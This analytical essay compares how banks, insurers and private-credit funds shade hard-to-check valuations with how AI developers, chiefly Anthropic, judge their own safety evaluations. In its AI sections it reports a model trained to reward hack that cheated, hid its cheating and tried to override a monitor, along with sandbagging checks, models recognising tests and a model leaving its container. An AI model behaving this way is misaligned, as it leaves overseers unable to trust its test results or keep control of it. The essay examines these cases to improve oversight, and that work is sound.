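Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) studied German banks as they moved loans from standard risk weights to their own models. Sen and Sharma summarize the study as showing that model-based rules let banks under-report default probabilities and risk weights. Behn and colleagues could check the estimates against later defaults. Loans under the banks' own models had lower estimated risk than loans still under the standard approach, but borrowers defaulted on them more often. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risk the models left out.

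*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used a design much like that of Hanley and colleagues. Several American banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than the other lenders.

Banks report a daily trading loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, so outsiders can count how often they exceed it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks exceeded the figure they had reported more often in the quarter after their capital fell.

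The German and trading studies are especially persuasive because they compare estimates with outcomes, so their findings do not depend on other firms being right. Regulators could also use outcomes to check claims about the safeguards on an AI product already on sale, by counting how many attacks succeed, but they could not check claims about rare catastrophes this way.

### When the firm knows best

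Other studies have found that managers' discretion makes reported values more accurate. Altamuro and Zhang (2013) studied mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to a fee for collecting homeowners' payments for the loans' owners. A right's value depends largely on how soon the homeowners will pay off their mortgages, which the bank collecting the payments is well placed to judge. They found that values based on managers' own Level 3 inputs reflected the rights' cash flows and risks better than values based on Level 2 market inputs. The few market prices available came from other bundles of mortgages, with different homeowners.

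Robinson and colleagues cite Barth, Landsman and Rendleman (1998) as evidence that managers can use private information to make better estimates than outsiders. Mahieux's *Fair Value Accounting, Illiquid Assets, and Financial Stability* builds the same idea into a theoretical model of bank regulation, in which Level 2 values use only public information, while Level 3 values can also use a bank's noisy private information. A regulator who banned Level 3 estimates would prevent banks from shading them but would also lose that private information.

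Some firms instead report cautious values. Badia, Duro, Peñalva and Ryan studied companies that held financial instruments between 2007 and 2014, and found this tendency where markets were illiquid. IESE Insight describes this as consistent with firms trying to reduce the discount that investors apply to such values. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on income unrelated to fair values.

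These findings conflict less with the evidence of shading than they seem to. Altamuro and Zhang tested whether values move with the cash flows behind them, whereas Hanley and colleagues tested whether values are too high. A bank that overstated its servicing rights by 5% every year could still do very well on the first test. The cautious firms also seem to have had a different motive. They were apparently trying to win over skeptical investors, while the insurers and banks that shaded their values were trying to satisfy a capital rule.

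An AI developer likewise often knows more about its model than any outsider, including which prompts and tools bring out its abilities. Regulators who ignored internal evaluations because the developer has a stake in the results would lose much of the best evidence. They would do better to use the results and check them for bias.

### Private credit in 2025 and 2026

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. The loans seldom trade, and the funds usually value them with Level 3 inputs. Outsiders see some of these values because business development companies (BDCs), a type of American lending fund, publish theirs every quarter. FTI Consulting's *Private Credit* cites an estimate that BDCs hold about 40% of the market's assets.

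FTI Consulting examined the 50 largest holdings of each of the 20 largest business development companies, up to 1,000 positions in all, and found 34 loans with matching terms that at least two of the companies owned. Even in the most open part of this market, most large loans have no matching loan at another company to compare them with.

When two funds own the same loan, their values can differ by five or even ten points, according to *Daily Pricing Is Not Daily Liquidity* by PIMCO, a large asset manager. PIMCO attributes this to managers using different inputs and not having to trade at the prices they report. KBRA, a credit rating agency, disagrees in *Private Credit*, calling the large differences isolated incidents and the funds' valuations rigorous. It also argues that reasonable people will disagree about a struggling borrower, and that most differences are irrelevant because the fund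 will hold the loan until the borrower repays it in full.

KBRA is right that disagreement alone does not show shading, as the large but mostly offsetting errors at property insurers illustrate. Showing it would require checking whether the high values cluster among the funds with the most to gain from them. KBRA's point about repayment is less convincing, because an investor who leaves a fund before the loans mature may receive a price based on the fund's reported values. If those values are too high, the investors who stay bear the cost.

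Some BDCs are listed on an exchange, so their reported values can also be compared with a market price. Their shares have traded below the value that they report for their assets. Morningstar's *Ignoring Reality or Overreacting?* interprets this as investors judging that managers overvalue their loans, but leaves open whether the investors are overreacting. PIMCO's *What BDC Markets Are Signaling About Private Credit Valuations* (August 2026) argues that the reported values remained high compared with those of similar loans that do trade. PIMCO has money at stake in credit markets, so it is not a neutral judge.

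The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a review of private fund valuations in March 2025. It sent a questionnaire to 36 firms, then requested documents and visited offices, according to Ropes & Gray's *Private Markets Valuations*. Many firms followed good practice. Most had a valuation committee, but ACA Group's *FCA Private Markets Valuation Review* reports that some lacked detailed records of how they reached decisions. Firms had generally recognized that managers whose fees depend on asset values have a reason to inflate them. They had often only partly documented other reasons to do so, such as to advertise unrealized gains or to make a fund's borrowing look smaller relative to its assets. Clifford Chance's *FCA Private Asset Valuations Review* (2025) adds that the FCA found weaknesses in firms' procedures for revaluing assets between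 scheduled valuations.

Regulation Tomorrow's *Private market valuation practices* (2025) points out that the FCA did not try to validate the firms' values independently. Investors can therefore learn from its review whether a firm had a sensible process, but not whether the resulting values were right. Similarly, an outside reviewer who checks an AI developer's procedures without repeating any of its tests cannot establish whether the test results are right.

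American authorities became more active in 2026:

- In March, a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state insurance regulators, put forward a proposal to make insurers state explicitly which fair value level they used, as the minutes in NAIC (2026) record. By August it was seeking fuller reporting on fair values, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*.
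- On September 28, two senior officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reminded managers, boards and auditors of the existing rules on valuing private assets, especially private credit, as described in WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026).
- In early October, the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued private-credit loans, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*.

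*The worry hanging over private credit* (DiMauro, 2026) reported the same week that investors have gone further and alleged that some of Wall Street's biggest firms inflated their values. The allegation, the reminder of the rules and the open inquiry all show concern, but none establishes that a firm shaded its values.

### When shading appears

The clearest condition for shading is an incentive to do it. In 2008, life insurers' models gave lower spreads mainly for bonds at risk of a write-down. Sen and Sharma found no difference for the safest bonds, even though the same companies valued them.

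| Type of bond | How much lower the spread was with the insurer's own model, 2008 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rated A or better | No difference |
| Rated BBB | 1.0 |
| Rated BB | 2.9 |
| Rated B or below | 8.5 |
| Only bond from its issuer | 2.5 |
| Issued by a private company | 3.2 |
| Privately placed | 3.9 |

The last three rows suggest that scarce comparison data is a second condition. A privately placed bond is sold directly to a few investors instead of on the open market, so a regulator has little to compare an insurer's figure with. Shading was also about 0.6 points worse when only one or two insurers owned the bond.

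Firms can choose to own assets that few others hold, which leaves less data to compare their valuations against. Until 2008, insurers had to obtain their bond valuations through a central office. After a rule change let them bypass it, the insurers that had relied most on their own models bought more opaque bonds and more bonds with few other owners. AI developers can similarly choose whether to base a safety claim on a test that others can run or on one that only their own staff can run.

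Weak oversight is the third condition, but the evidence on it is less simple. The average state had one financial examiner for every four insurers, and about half the states carried out only scheduled examinations. Sen and Sharma found less shading in states with more examiners, more unscheduled examinations or bigger budgets. They accounted for the size and capital of each state's insurers, but stricter states could still differ in other ways.

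That relationship held only for bonds with more than one owner in the state, and extra supervision made no detectable difference for bonds with a single owner. State regulators told Koo and colleagues that they typically compare an insurer's value for a security with other insurers' values, and ask for a correction if it is very different. When there is no other value, an examiner has to judge the insurer's model without that comparison.

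An unreleased AI model has only one owner, its developer. If the evidence from insurers carries over, hiring more inspectors to read the developer's reports would do little unless some could also measure the model themselves.

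## Where does judgement enter an internal AI safety evaluation?

Staff at an AI developer make choices at every stage of a safety evaluation, from picking which risks to test to wording the conclusion. Most of these choices have several defensible options, and some options make the model look safer than others. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether it came from a sensible choice, a convenient one or a mistake.

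| Choice | How it can make a model look safer |
|---|---|
| Which risks to test | Leave a risk out, or define it narrowly |
| Which version of the model to test | Test an early version that is weaker than the final one |
| How much elicitation to do | Stop after a few attempts with basic tools |
| How to score the answers | Count a partly successful answer as a failure |
| Where to put the threshold | Raise or reword it once models come close |
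| Which runs to report | Publish the lowest score |
| How to word the conclusion | Use a phrase with no fixed meaning, such as "very low" |

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its own evaluations and mistakes.

### Choosing the risks, the model and the effort

Anthropic's risk reports cover only a few kinds of catastrophe. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August 2026 edition leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories. How Anthropic defines each category matters as much as which categories it includes. Its February definition of sabotage was broad enough to include a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, although much of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to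 what the models were trying to do.

Developers also have to decide where to end a list of dangers. Anthropic names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argues that the risk from all other pathways is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), an online post, finds this argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried its best to think of others.

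Developers keep training a model while they test it, so they must also decide which version a result describes. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a "helpful-only" version. Including early versions can reveal a problem that later training hides, but a rate calculated across all four versions is not the rate for the model that customers use.

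Elicitation takes time, which developers are usually short of. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve the elicitation. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

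An evaluation's result can depend heavily on which tools the testers try. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another online post, cites a task on which Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with one experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. The threshold for that task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

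### Scoring answers and setting thresholds

Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade the 1,000 transcripts. A researcher followed up on any transcript that scored above zero for sandbagging or at least three out of ten for generally concerning behavior. With a cutoff of five instead of three, the researcher would have had less to read but might have missed something. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* calls it circular for Anthropic to use its own models to look for flaws in its models, since a grader may share the flaw it is looking for.

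The same trade-off affects how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude. thezvi reports that a second round of automatic filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards most of the real problems in two of the categories tested. Anthropic's researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand, so the number of reviewers limits how sensitive the monitoring can be.

A score also depends on which tasks the developer keeps. CoBench, one of Anthropic's newer tests, measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, solves reliably. Model 2, an unreleased model, scored 62.8% on the rest, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

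Leaving out easy tasks is sensible because they no longer distinguish between strong models. But if Anthropic had kept an equal number of easy tasks and Model 2 had solved 95% of them, it would have scored 79% with no change in its ability. The 85% threshold would then need to be higher too, so neither figure means much to a reader who doesn't know how Anthropic chose the tasks.

Developers can also change a threshold's wording. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Those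 models might well have crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic says the revision more closely tracks the danger it is concerned about. That may be true, since "significantly help" is vague enough to include a good textbook. thezvi accepts substitution for experts as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way around it. A developer could address this suspicion by reporting, for one or two editions, whether its models meet the old wording as well as the new.

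### Reporting the lowest of five runs

Suppose a model can solve half of a large pool of dangerous tasks. A tester draws 100 tasks at random and runs the model once on each. The score will usually be close to 50% but not exact, because some draws include more tasks the model can solve than others. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

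The tester now repeats the exercise five times with fresh tasks and publishes only the lowest score. The lowest of five independent draws from a bell curve falls on average 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the published score will average 50 − 1.16 × 5, or about 44%. The tester has made no false statement about that score, because the model did get it in that run. With twenty runs, the lowest score would average about 41%.

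The effect is larger when a decision depends on a threshold. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more, it will wrongly omit them for this model about 16% of the time if it uses a single run, and about 58% of the time if it uses the lowest of five.

A reader can correct for most of this by adding back about 6 points, but only if they know there were five runs, so the number of runs is one of the most useful facts a developer can disclose. It is also useful to disclose runs that the developer abandoned because something seemed to have gone wrong. Testers often have good reasons to discard a run, such as a crashed tool, but they may look harder for such reasons when they dislike the score.

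If the five runs differ only by luck, their average score is the best single estimate. If they differ in their prompts or tools, the highest score is more relevant, because someone trying to misuse the model would use whatever worked best. The developer then needs to confirm that score with new tasks, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

### The survey of 16 employees

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were reaching the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The fullest account is in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organization that tests AI models and that received the survey questions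 under a nondisclosure agreement.

The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven of the 16 people who answered chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify what they had meant. It explained afterwards that some had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" and that others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. In the risk report it wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

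One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be right, but it still leaves the question unanswered, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR suggested that Anthropic report instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR also noticed that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the improvements, which slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and wrote an updated review on that basis.

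Even if the sentence were corrected, readers would learn little about the risk from it. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. METR considered this a significant flaw and recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

METR's other criticisms of the survey varied in weight:

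- **Calibration:** METR had run randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they left it skeptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It was especially doubtful that staff could judge the limits of a model they had barely used. It rated this as significant.
- **Follow-up:** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR rated this as minor and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, though it saw only summaries of the messages.
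- **Framing:** The title and introduction told staff that the survey would help rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR rated this as minor.
- **Size:** METR rated the small number of respondents as minor.

METR probably gave too little weight to the one-sided follow-up. Some of the eleven may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant, but Anthropic did not follow up with them. Checking only the alarming answers can remove errors that make a model look dangerous while leaving those that make it look safe. Insurers who switched price sources corrected bond values in a similarly one-sided way.

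The sample is also small enough to miss a sizable minority. If 17% of a company's staff thought a model met a threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. It is unclear whether Anthropic chose its 16 at random. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure.

METR raised two further problems that a better survey could not have fixed. Anthropic had not explicitly argued for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It had also considered only full automation, although AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

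METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. A regulator deciding in February whether to accept the claim would not have had the evidence from those months of public use, and neither would anyone assessing an unreleased model.

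### What "very low" means

The February report states the same finding more confidently in its summary table than in its body. In the table, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from" being able to automate the necessary research. In the body, it wrote only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic had said that ruling out its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

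Verbal ratings can also stay the same while the models change. In 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records. In February 2026, Anthropic used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6. The risk may have doubled or halved between the two reports and still fit that phrase.

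In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, the category that had replaced sabotage, from "very low" to "low". It said it did so because recent incidents had increased its uncertainty, though its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi found "very low" hard to reconcile with the report's rating of the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

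Staff disagreed about the change, which a one-word rating does not show. Anthropic gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and published them, but did not rewrite the section.

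Some conclusions describe a decision instead of a finding. Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" (the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 capabilities (which concern novel ones). Treating a model as dangerous without proof is cautious, but treating it as lacking a more dangerous ability is less so, because readers can't tell from the wording whether the tests showed that the ability was absent or merely failed to show that it was present.

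### A filter that did not run

Some safety claims are wrong even though nobody made a convenient choice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

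The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", as The Next Web quotes Anthropic. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 safety-testing transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potentially dual-use content but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.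 The search also involved judgement, since staff relied on a model to select which of the 133 million exchanges they should see.

The gap was open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it relied on the filters to argue that the risk from known weapons was very low. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has revised the rating for that date to low. The bug bounty could not have revealed the problem, because it measures how well the filters stop harmful requests that pass through them, and these requests did not pass through the filters.

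This looks like an honest error, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to want contractors to use unfiltered models and reported the gap itself. But incentives can influence which errors go unnoticed. Paying customers complain within hours if a filter wrongly blocks them, but one that fails to run may draw no complaints for months. Developers therefore have to search deliberately for mistakes that make them look safer than they are.

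Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown, and its other disclosures support this. It found that some of its training had accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of showing what it is doing. Anthropic estimated that this affected 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it acknowledged that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed, but then found more.

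### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness can make a result misleading even when the developer has been honest and careful. For example, Anthropic researchers trained a copy of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including tricking the grading system instead of doing the task (reward hacking). They then gave the copy coding problems that invite cheating.

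The trained copy cheated often. When the researchers described the exercise as a test of reward hacking, it cheated significantly less and often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. The same change of description made no significant difference to the model before this training. When researchers said they would check for cheating, the trained copy often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor.

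The experiment shows that a model can behave badly only rarely in a test it can recognize, yet do so often elsewhere. It does not show how common this is among ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately created the tendency and explicitly told the model it was being tested.

A safety claim can depend heavily on what share of dangerous models a test catches, which the developer cannot tell from a pass alone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has dangerous tendencies, and that a safe model always passes the alignment test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5%. If dangerous models usually recognize the test and it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4%.

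*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* summarizes Anthropic's position that its alignment assessment, which it has stress-tested, is robust to evaluation awareness. In the same report, Anthropic lists a limitation: evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". thezvi argues that evaluation awareness undermines alignment tests most when a model is dangerous, which is when the tests matter most. The calculation above supports this, because a safe model passes whether or not it recognizes the test.

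Bias, error and evaluation awareness therefore call for different checks. Bias tends to push results towards the answer the developer prefers, so it helps to set the method in advance and report every run. A second person with access to the systems may catch an error such as the missing filter. These measures don't help much against evaluation awareness, because an independent tester who repeats the same recognizable test will get the same misleading pass. Testers need to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving as it would in real use.

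### Is there evidence of deliberate misstatement?

None of these cases shows a developer publishing a safety result it knew to be false. The closest is Anthropic's sentence about the 16 employees, because Anthropic knew that one of them had never directly answered. But it had already disclosed in the model's system card that five people first gave other answers, and it told METR about the missing answer. A company trying to deceive would probably have hidden both facts, so it is more likely that Anthropic was overconfident about what the fifth person meant.

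Evidence of incomplete disclosure is easier to find. In July 2026, Anthropic revealed cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked the company about them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of those questions was how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment meant to confine it. Declining to answer is different from answering falsely, but it leaves outsiders just as unable to judge how often models do this.

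The lack of proven lies is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to detect a lie. METR learned about the missing survey answer from Anthropic, and the public learned about the filter gap the same way. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals' safeguards may have worked better, or the rivals may have looked less hard for failures or chosen not to report them. Judging developers by the number of mistakes they admit would therefore make a developer look less trustworthy for being open.

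## How well do auditors check estimates built on unobservable inputs?

Auditors can usually confirm that a firm used the right data, followed a sensible procedure and calculated correctly. They are much worse at judging which of several defensible assumptions is right, and the value of a Level 3 asset often depends mainly on that choice. Large errors regularly remain after an audit. All the property insurers that Hogan and colleagues studied had auditors, yet many of their bond values were far from the consensus.

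### Testing the firm's process

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing American listed companies. In December 2018 it adopted a single standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, to replace three older ones, according to an SEC notice. Under this standard, an auditor can test the process the company used, build an independent estimate, look at what happened after the reporting date, or combine these approaches.

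To test the process, the auditor examines the firm's method, data and most important assumptions. For the $100 million loan, the auditor would read the contract to confirm the amount and the payment date, check that discounting is an acceptable method, and recalculate 100 / 1.10^5. If the fund had changed its method since the previous year, the auditor would have to find out why. These checks have clear answers and catch mistakes. If the fund had entered the payment date a year too early, it would have valued the loan at $68.3 million instead of $62.1 million, and the auditor would find the error by reading the contract.

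The 10% discount rate is harder to check. The auditor has to compare it with economic conditions, market information, the fund's own experience and the assumptions the fund uses elsewhere. If the fund discounts a loan to a very similar borrower at 12%, the auditor can ask why, and a poor answer is evidence against the 10%. But if the fund uses 10% for both loans, the auditor can't tell from the comparison whether that rate is right.

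For an unobservable input, the auditor must also find out how the firm arrived at it and whether the firm considered the available information. A fund with a valuation committee, careful minutes and a written case for 10% will do well on this test, but a committee that wanted 10% from the start could produce the same minutes.

### Building an independent estimate

Auditors who build their own estimate may use their own methods, data and assumptions, or borrow some of the company's. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) gives the example of an auditor who keeps the company's method but substitutes different assumptions. For the loan, the method is one line of arithmetic, so the auditor's main task is to choose a rate. They might start from the returns on traded loans to similar companies, add something because this loan is hard to sell, and conclude that buyers would demand a return of 10% to 12%.

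An independent estimate can show that the value a firm reports is unreasonable. If the fund had used 7%, it would have reported $71.3 million, far above the auditor's range. The test is strongest when the auditor's inputs come from outside the firm, and it adds less the more the auditor borrows the firm's data or assumptions. The auditor has to test anything borrowed in the same way as when testing the firm's process.

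PCAOB staff also warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. An auditor who knows that the fund reported $62.1 million may keep looking for data until the range includes that number. Working out the range before seeing the fund's value would reduce this danger.

### Using later events

Auditors usually sign their report weeks or months after the reporting date, and events in between may help them check an estimate. Suppose the fund sells the loan for $57.5 million two months after the end of the year. That price implies a return of about 12%, so the 10% now looks too low. The sale is the best evidence of the three because a buyer actually paid that price, so neither the fund nor the auditor had to guess what a buyer would want.

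The sale is evidence only to the extent that it reflects conditions on the reporting date. If the borrower lost its biggest customer in January, the asset could have been fairly valued at $62.1 million in December and still have sold for a fair price of $57.5 million in February. Such changes become more likely as time passes, so later events are weaker evidence. The larger problem is that assets with no market are rarely sold at all, and the borrower will repay years after the auditor has signed.

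### When the range is wider than materiality

Suppose materiality for this fund is $1 million. The auditor's range of discount rates, 10% to 12%, gives values between $56.7 million and $62.1 million, a spread of more than five times materiality. To narrow the spread to $1 million, the auditor would need to know the right discount rate to within about 0.4 of a percentage point, and nobody has market data that precise for a loan that never trades. The auditor can say that $62.1 million is within the reasonable range, but cannot certify that it is a better value than $58 million.

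When a firm's value falls outside the auditor's range, the PCAOB requires the auditor to measure the misstatement from the closest reasonable value. If the fund reported $64 million, the misstatement would be $1.9 million measured from the top of the range, compared with $4.6 million measured from the middle. If it reported $62.1 million, the top of the range, there would be no misstatement. The range must be limited to outcomes that the auditor has evidence for, but poor evidence usually leaves more outcomes looking reasonable, so firms have the most freedom where their values are hardest to check.

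The loan is not an extreme case. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined public companies' reported estimates and found that those based on management's own models and inputs could have ranges of uncertainty many times larger than materiality. Auditors can't solve this by working harder, because the information that would narrow the range may not exist.

Auditors can learn more by looking at many estimates together, and AS 2501 requires them to consider bias both in single estimates and in the total. Suppose the fund owns 20 such loans and values every one at the top of the auditor's range. None of the values is a misstatement, but together they are more than $50 million above the middle of the ranges. If an honest manager's values were equally likely to fall in either half of the range, independently for each loan, all 20 would fall in the upper half about once in a million times. In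 practice the values aren't independent, since a manager who is sincerely optimistic about the economy will choose low rates for every loan. The pattern still gives the auditor good reason to challenge the fund, which a single loan valued at the top of its range would not.

### What auditors do in practice

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed experienced auditors about how they handle complex estimates and found that the auditors tended to verify the details of management's model instead of forming their own view of the value. Hogan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that auditors rely too much on management's process. An auditor working this way can document support for every input without considering what a buyer would pay for the loan.

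Cannon and Bedard (2017) studied difficult fair-value audits through the experience of the people who carried them out. Hogan and colleagues cite their work, together with a later field study by Glover and colleagues (2019), for several reasons why auditors struggle:

- the assumptions are highly subjective;
- outside suppliers cannot or will not give details of the data in their models;
- the client's managers do not understand the valuation well enough;
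- the guidance for auditors is not concise;
- auditors and regulators interpret the standards differently.

A regulator could fix the last two by writing better rules, and could perhaps pressure the outside suppliers, but better rules would not make the assumptions less subjective.

Both studies depend on auditors' accounts of their own work, and auditors have some reason to blame difficult circumstances. But inspectors have seen similar habits. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* lists common failings at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors had not identified which assumptions mattered. Others had matched the assumptions to documents without judging whether they were reasonable, or had only asked managers about them and redone the calculations. For the loan, the last of these would mean asking the fund's manager why they chose 10% and confirming that 100 / 1.10^5 is 62.1.

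### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits every year. Its most serious kind of finding about an audit, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest figures, in Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, cover 780 audits by 143 firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market.

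| Auditors | Audits with a serious deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, American firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other American firms outside the global networks, over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other American firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

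These rates cover every part of an audit, but estimates are a frequent cause of deficiencies. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) traces deficiencies in several of the worst areas, including investment securities, loan losses and company takeovers, to auditors who had not tested estimates properly. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) lists "testing an estimate" among the most common deficiencies in 2025 at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest American firms after the Big Four. About a third of the audits that inspectors reviewed at each of these two firms had a serious deficiency of some kind.

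An inspection measures how well the auditor supported the opinion, so a deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually lack the information to tell whether they were, so the auditor often goes back and does more work. That work sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers a material misstatement that the auditor had missed. Even a well-supported opinion on a Level 3 asset can cover a wide range of values.

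The rates also overstate how often ordinary audits fail, because inspectors choose many risky ones. In 2024 they paid particular attention to banks and mutual funds with Level 3 investments. Staff expected 37% of the audits chosen for risk that year to have a serious deficiency, compared with 19% of those chosen at random. In 2023 the two figures were almost equal, at 40% and 39%. But inspectors read only part of each audit they select, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, so they will miss some failings.

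George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the improvement at the Big Four in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculates that such a large fall in the rate would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% instead of 8%. He suspects that the PCAOB's new board, or the SEC, which oversees it, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but he admits this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

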